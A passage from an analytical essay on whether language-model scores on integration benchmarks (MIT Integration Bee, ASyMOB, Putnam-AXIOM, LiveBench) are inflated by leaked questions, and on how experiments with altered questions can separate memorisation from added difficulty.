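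GPT-4o has been tested on both old and new exam questions. It scored 39 to 47 percent in Gregg's tests, depending on the temperature, and *LADDER* reports a score of 42 percent on the 2025 exam. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff of the original GPT-4o, so most of Gregg's questions were online before the cutoff and the 2025 questions were not. If leakage had inflated the older scores, one might expect a lower score in 2025, but the results show no clear drop.

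This is weak evidence against leakage. Gregg told the models to give only the solution, which probably lowered the scores on the old papers and could hide a benefit from leaked answers. The two studies also marked the answers differently, and nobody has published enough human results to show whether the 2025 paper was harder than the earlier ones.

The 2025 paper also has only 20 questions, so the score of 42 percent has a standard error of about 11 points. Including the error in the old score barely changes this. With the default setting, the true advantage on old papers could be anywhere from about $-25$ to $+19$ points. Averaging several runs would narrow this range somewhat, but the results would still be consistent with either no leakage or quite a lot.

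Gregg's data may already allow a cleaner comparison, since they record the year of each question. The 2024 qualifier took place after GPT-4o's cutoff, and Gregg used the same prompt and marking for every year. Comparing that exam with the other 280 or so questions would remove two of the differences between the studies, but only 20 questions would be new.

So few questions can't reveal a small leak. Suppose a model has a 42 percent chance on each of 20 integrals, and then the answer to one of them leaks. Its chance on that question rises to 100 percent, so it gains 0.58 of a question on average, or 2.9 points. In general, if $m$ of $n$ answers leak, a model with success rate $p$ gains

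$$\frac{m(1-p)}{n} .$$

A gain of 2.9 points is far smaller than the standard error. Eight answers would have to leak before the expected gain exceeded the about 22 points that luck could plausibly produce. For a model that already scores 90 percent, one leaked answer adds half a point on average.

Individual answers can be better evidence of leakage than the total score. If a model fails at routine substitutions but immediately gives the correct answer to the hardest question on the exam, that question was probably in its training data. Researchers can test this by changing a number in the question and checking whether the model still gets it right.

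### Preparation and leakage

Students are expected to study past exams, and doing so is not considered cheating. The 2025 champion, Karthik Vedula, studied ten years of MIT qualifiers as well as contests at Carnegie Mellon and Caltech, according to The Tech. He had also competed in an integration bee for high-school students. Much of this preparation resembles what *LADDER* did with its model.

Training can reasonably be counted as preparation rather than leakage if it would have helped just as much on another new paper by the same organisers. Learning how to integrate $\csc^2x\tan^{2024}x$ meets this standard because the method works for other exponents and for many other integrals, whereas memorising that the answer to question 9 is $1/(2025\cdot2026)$ would help only on that paper. Training on variants of the 2010 to 2024 papers was therefore preparation for the 2025 qualifier, but it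 would be leakage if the researchers then tested the model on the 2010 to 2024 papers.

The same reasoning applies to Gregg's scores. If the older qualifiers were in the models' training data, the models were like a student retaking papers after studying the answers. Vedula would presumably get nearly full marks on the 2019 qualifier, but that score wouldn't fairly measure how well Vedula could do on a new one.

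*LADDER*'s extra practice on failed questions, which raised the score from 73 to 90 percent, is harder to classify. The model didn't receive the official answers, so nothing leaked in the usual sense. But it practised on about 800 variants of each question it had failed, which would have helped less on a different exam. A student could do something similar only by taking the failed questions home and practising before another attempt. The 90 percent score is a fair result for a system that can practise on a problem before answering it, but it doesn't estimate how many integrals the model would solve at the first attempt on next year's exam.

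Even ordinary preparation makes a score weaker evidence of general mathematical ability, because the model may have improved at little besides the tricks common in the Bee. Preparation doesn't make the score a worse predictor of the model's result on the next Bee, which will probably have similar questions.

Piotrowski and Yang suggest using their collection of Bee problems for training as well as testing, but the collection no longer works as a test of a model that has trained on it. Once other developers add the problems to their training sets, people who use the test may not know which models have trained on them.

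## Experiments with altered questions

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized answers by comparing its scores on published questions and on altered versions of them, without access to its training data. A model that only remembers the answer to a question should fail when the question is changed, while one that knows the method should do as well as before if the same method still works. However, it is hard to change a question so that remembering the original answer doesn't help, without also making the question harder.

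### What counts as a harmless change

Question 9 of the 2025 qualifier, with the official answer from MIT, is a good example:

$$\int_0^1x^{2024}\left(1-x^{2025}\right)^{2025}dx=\frac{1}{2025\cdot2026}$$

Let $u=x^{2025}$. The derivative of $u$ is $2025x^{2024}$, so $x^{2024}\,dx$ becomes $du/2025$ and the integral becomes

$$\frac1{2025}\int_0^1(1-u)^{2025}\,du=\frac1{2025}\cdot\frac1{2026}.$$

This works because the exponent of $x$ outside the bracket is one less than the exponent of $x$ inside it. The same method works after any change that keeps this relation. For example, the answer for $x^{1999}(1-x^{2000})^{2025}$ is $1/(2000\cdot2026)$. A student who had solved the original would find this version hardly any harder, but a model that had memorised only the original answer would get it wrong.

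Now change only the first exponent, from 2024 to 2023. This looks like an even smaller edit, but the substitution leaves a stray power of $u$ behind:

$$\frac1{2025}\int_0^1u^{-1/2025}(1-u)^{2025}\,du=\frac1{2025}\,B\!\left(\tfrac{2024}{2025},\,2026\right)$$

Here $B$ is the Beta function, which most students meet only after first-year calculus, if at all. A model could be excellent at ordinary calculus, have no memory of question 9 and still fail this variant, so a lower score on it wouldn't show memorisation. The variant is also harder to mark, because the new value is only about 0.4 percent larger than the old one. A numerical check with a 1 percent tolerance, like the one in *LADDER*, would accept the old answer.

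A change to a question can also be too small to prevent recall, because a model that remembers the general answer $1/(n(n+1))$ can just substitute the new number. An unchanged score therefore rules out recall of one exact answer, but the model may still have recalled the pattern.

### Symbols, numbers and disguises

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, ran the largest of these experiments that includes integrals. They started with 100 "seed" questions, of which 30 are integrals and the rest cover differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions. They took 55 seeds from existing tests and olympiads and wrote the other 45. From the 100 seeds they produced a test of 35,368 questions. All figures here are from the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and may differ from those in the first version, from 2025.

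The researchers added between two and five letters to each seed by hand, and a program then removed letters or replaced them with numbers or more complicated expressions. Their own example of an acceptable change turns the integral of $x^2e^x$ into

$$\int x^2e^{Fx}\,dx=\frac{e^{Fx}\left(F^2x^2-2Fx+2\right)}{F^3}.$$

The solver still integrates by parts twice. Shalyt and colleagues would not accept $x^{2B}e^x$, because the unspecified power of $x$ requires a more advanced function, as does the careless change to question 9.

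The table shows each kind of change applied to this integral. The success rates are averages over 18 setups, counting a model with code and the same model without it as two setups.

| Change | Example | Questions | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seeds) | $\int x^2e^x\,dx$ | 100 | 74.6% |
| Symbolic | $\int x^2e^{Fx}\,dx$ | 1,348 | 58% |
| Numeric | $\int x^2e^{57x}\,dx$ | 4,590 | 57% |
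| Numeric, 100 random versions per seed | $\int x^2e^{83x}\,dx$ and so on | 10,000 | 49% |
| Equivalence | $\int(\sin^2Ax+\cos^2Ax)\,x^2e^x\,dx$ | 19,330 | 42% |
| Whole test | | 35,368 | 46.8% |

The fall from 74.6 to 46.8 percent depends heavily on the equivalence questions, which make up more than half of the test. They contain one or more expressions that equal 1, such as $\sin^2Ax+\cos^2Ax$. Some of these are much less obvious:

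$$\frac{\sinh\!\left(\log\!\left(Ax+\sqrt{A^2x^2+1}\right)\right)}{Ax}$$

Shalyt and colleagues confirmed that the models could simplify every such expression when it appeared alone. But a question with several of them takes more steps, with more chances for error, so even a student who had never seen the original question would probably do worse on the altered one.

The results for SymPy support this explanation. SymPy has no training data, so it can't have memorised the questions, yet its score fell from 100 percent on the seeds to 39.2 percent on the whole test, a bigger drop than the average model's. It scored 100 percent on the seeds partly because the researchers had used computer algebra to validate them, and its weaknesses differ from a language model's. Even so, a solver's score can fall sharply on these variants without memorisation.

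The most informative variants replace every added letter with the number 1. For example, the integral of $x^2e^x$ might become that of $x^2e^{1\cdot x}$, which is the same problem. In some cases this change lengthened the expression by only 3 to 4 percent but cut the success rate by half or more. Since the mathematics is no harder, the drop could be due to memorisation or simply to sensitivity to unusual notation.

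To see how much a leaked seed would help, the researchers put the seed and its answer in the prompt. On the variants with 1s, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 2 percent, GPT-4o by 27 percent and Nvidia's Nemotron Super by 43.5 percent. On variants with three-digit numbers or three added letters, the average gains were only 2, 5.1 and 6.8 percent, so leaked seeds shouldn't distort scores on these harder variants much.

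These results also weaken the claim that memorisation caused the falls. GPT-4o and Nemotron would presumably have gained less from being given the answers if they had already memorised them. The experiment is poor evidence that models had memorised these particular answers, though Shalyt and colleagues may be right to conclude that models rely on memorised patterns, if "patterns" means familiar forms of question.

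### Code and stronger models

The same experiment shows large differences between models:

| Model | Seeds, no code | Whole test, no code | Seeds, with code | Whole test, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 16.8% | 76% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 48.9% | 83% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 78.5% | 87% | 69.5% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 78.1% | 92% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.3% | not tested | not tested |

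Running code doubled GPT-4o's score on the whole test, but it lowered o4-mini's slightly and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9 points. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the likely reason is that a simple call to SymPy can't solve most of the questions the best models still miss. Neither GPT-4o nor the algebra systems could solve one integral alone, but GPT-4o succeeded after the researchers told it to simplify the integral first and then use code.

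Without code, the three strongest models kept about 82 percent of their seed score on the whole test, while GPT-4o kept 42 percent. The falls are much closer in percentage points, at roughly 16 to 17 for the three strongest models and 23 for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had a lower seed score. Comparisons between strong and weak models can therefore differ considerably depending on whether a paper reports falls in percentage points or as a share of the seed score.

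Questions from a shared source, such as variants of one seed, add less information than unrelated questions. After allowing for the difficulty of each question and the strength of each model, Shalyt and colleagues estimate that their 35,368 questions carry about as much information as 1,440 unrelated ones, which is still plenty to establish the average fall in scores. The seed scores are less certain than the variant scores because they come from only 100 questions with one try each.

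### Altered competition questions

Two other projects alter integrals from competitions or textbooks. For one of them, AntiderivBench, Piotrowski and Yang used symbolic manipulation to make harder versions of Bee questions. These keep the test useful once models have mastered the originals, but they are a poor test for memorisation, because even a model that had not memorised the originals would be expected to score lower on harder questions.

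Tang and colleagues built INTEGRALBENCH from a textbook and three series of integration competitions. They marked each formula on the printed page, converted it to text and checked it by hand. If a formula contained free parameters, a language model wrote a program to choose numbers for them. People then rated the difficulty of each of the 317 integrals from 1 to 5. The collection cost about $485, nearly all of it for human labour.

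One of its questions has the answer $\frac\pi4\log3$, which the dataset also records in the unsimplified form

$$\frac\pi4\log\frac{1+0.5}{1-0.5}.$$

The source evidently had a general formula with a letter in place of the 0.5. Replacing the letter with a number makes a question that may never have appeared in print, but a model that has memorised the general formula can still answer it in one step. Tang and colleagues also announce a "term-rewriting" method for generating variants that leakage would not affect. They report results by model, difficulty and answer length, but do not compare results on original and rewritten integrals. The INTEGRALBENCH results therefore show more about which integrals are hard than about memorisation. Models correctly answered nearly all the questions rated 1 or 2, but often almost none of the hardest.

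The Putnam competition provides better evidence. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 of its problems and includes programs that generate variants of 100 of them. For 63 problems the programs change only the names of variables, and for the other 37 they also change numbers. The researchers also reworded the problems.

A problem from 2011 shows how well this can work. It defines a type of spiral path and asks how many points, with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011, can never be the end of one. The answer is 10,053. In the variant the limit is 4680 and the answer is 23,398. For a limit of $N$, the solution's count comes to

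$$(N+1)+N+N+(N-1)+(N-2)=5N-2,$$

so the argument is identical and the larger number adds no real work. This is about as close to a harmless change as one can get.

All 19 models in the study did worse on the variants, including the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. The size of o1-preview's drop is unclear because the abstract gives 19.6 points, or 46.8 percent of the original score, while the main text gives 17 percent. The 46.8 percent figure appears to come from mistakenly dividing the drop on the 100 altered problems by the model's score on all 522 problems, instead of its score on the original versions of those 100.

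Gulati and colleagues also deliberately leaked questions by training a model on the test material until it stopped improving. Its score rose from 23 to 80 percent on the originals and from 12 to 33 percent on the variants. The gap grew from 11 to 47 points, so a comparison with variants can expose severe leakage. But the training also inflated the score on the variants, which nearly tripled. In 63 of the variants, only the names and wording were new, so the old answers remained correct. If the model had reproduced the old answers to 80 percent of those problems, it would have scored about 50 percent from them alone. It scored only 33 percent, so the new names and wording evidently prevented it from reproducing many of the answers.

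Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested renaming separately. They used 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. For each one they made four versions with new variable names, some of them deliberately misleading, and a fifth that changes the setting but keeps the overall plan of the solution. Renaming typically cost the 18 models about 2 points, and changing the setting cost about 10. Some of the strongest models lost more than that:

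| Model | Original problems | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 38.6% |

Hao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble carrying a plan over to a new setting. Their own example suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. A 1938 problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made partly from two cones, and the ratio of height to radius is $\tfrac25\sqrt5$. The altered buoy has one cone. The steps are the same, but the ratio $t$ is now the solution of

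$$15t^3-32t^2+96t-128=0,$$

which is about 1.552. A contestant would much rather have the first problem. Hao and colleagues also gave models the opening of an expert's solution to problems they had failed. This helped significantly with renamed problems but not with changed settings. That fits their conclusion, but it is also what would happen if the remaining algebra had become harder.

The median model missed 40 percent of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Total scores fell by only about 2 points, however, so models also solved many renamed problems whose originals they had missed. A good part of the 40 percent is probably ordinary variation between tries, because each model tried each version only once. Repeating the original questions unchanged would measure that variation.

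### Generating new integrals

Researchers can also avoid old questions altogether. In *LiveBench* (2024), a test designed to limit contamination, a program draws a random function, differentiates it and asks the model to recover the original. One question was to integrate

$$5\sec^2(5x+1)-8\sin(7-8x).$$

The first term is the derivative of $\tan(5x+1)$ and the second is the derivative of $-\cos(7-8x)$. The program can produce an unlimited number of such questions, each with a correct answer. Nobody can leak a particular question before the program produces it, although a developer can train a model on millions of similar ones.

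These questions lack a setter's ideas. Anyone who knows the standard rules can integrate the two terms above separately. A generator could in principle produce question 13 of the 2025 qualifier by differentiating $\tfrac12\arctan(x^2e^{2x})$, but nothing would lead it to choose that function over a thousand duller ones. A person chose it, presumably because the substitution $v=xe^x$ is well hidden. A program that starts from an antiderivative also cannot produce an integral that has no antiderivative formula, such as those on the Bee that can be solved only by using a symmetry.

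Generated integrals also have no human results to compare with. A score of 60 percent on the 2025 qualifier is slightly better than the average contestant's, but the same score on a batch of random derivatives could be good or poor, depending on the generator's settings. Li and colleagues set their generator to produce integrals that most small models could solve confidently, because they were studying how models handle several tasks in one prompt. If a model can solve every integral alone, its failures on the combined prompt must come from the combination or from chance. Experiments on memorisation need a similar check that the altered question is no harder than the original.

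### Separating memory from difficulty

In the experiments with Putnam problems and with ASyMOB's seeds, models do worse on altered questions, and the size of the fall depends mostly on the kind of change. New names lowered scores only slightly in Hao and colleagues' study, but changes that add steps or awkward algebra lower them far more. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the fall came from added difficulty, so the average fall on a mixed set of changes is not a measure of memorisation.

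A good control would be to give both versions to people. If students who had seen neither version also scored 10 points lower on the variants, a similar fall for a model would need no special explanation. None of these projects reports such a comparison. The Bee, which had 53 contestants in 2025, would be a convenient place to try it.

Another is to make the same kinds of change to questions from before and after a model's training cutoff. Added difficulty should lower the scores on both sets, while memorised answers can help only with the old originals. The part of the fall due to memory is then

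$$(\text{old originals}-\text{old variants})-(\text{new originals}-\text{new variants}).$$

Suppose altering the questions lowers a model's score from 60 to 45 percent on old Bee questions and from 50 to 40 percent on new ones. The estimated effect of leakage is then $15-10$, or 5 points. One new qualifier has too few questions to measure an effect this small. With scores near 50 percent, one run and a correlation of 0.5 between each question and its variant, the fall on the new paper alone has a standard error of about 11 points. Three new qualifiers would reduce this to about 6.5 points, which is enough to detect heavy leakage but not a few remembered answers.

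### Whether the newest models still fall

The best evidence on altered integrals is a little old. Shalyt and colleagues published their final version in 2026, but the strongest models they tested, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Belyy and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, tested the newer GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 1,500 hard integrals, some from the Bee and some from ASyMOB. They describe these models as strong even without a computer algebra system. They pool original and altered questions, so we can't tell from their results whether a gap between the two remains.

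Evidence from other competitions is mixed. Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 study that made 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems and found the leading models largely unaffected. In their own work, a model newer than the main 18 still did much worse on problems with changed settings than on those with new names. As of late 2026, cosmetic changes probably no longer lower the best models' scores much, while changes that make the mathematics harder probably still do, as they would for a person. Even cosmetic changes may still affect smaller and older models, including those in most published experiments on the Bee.
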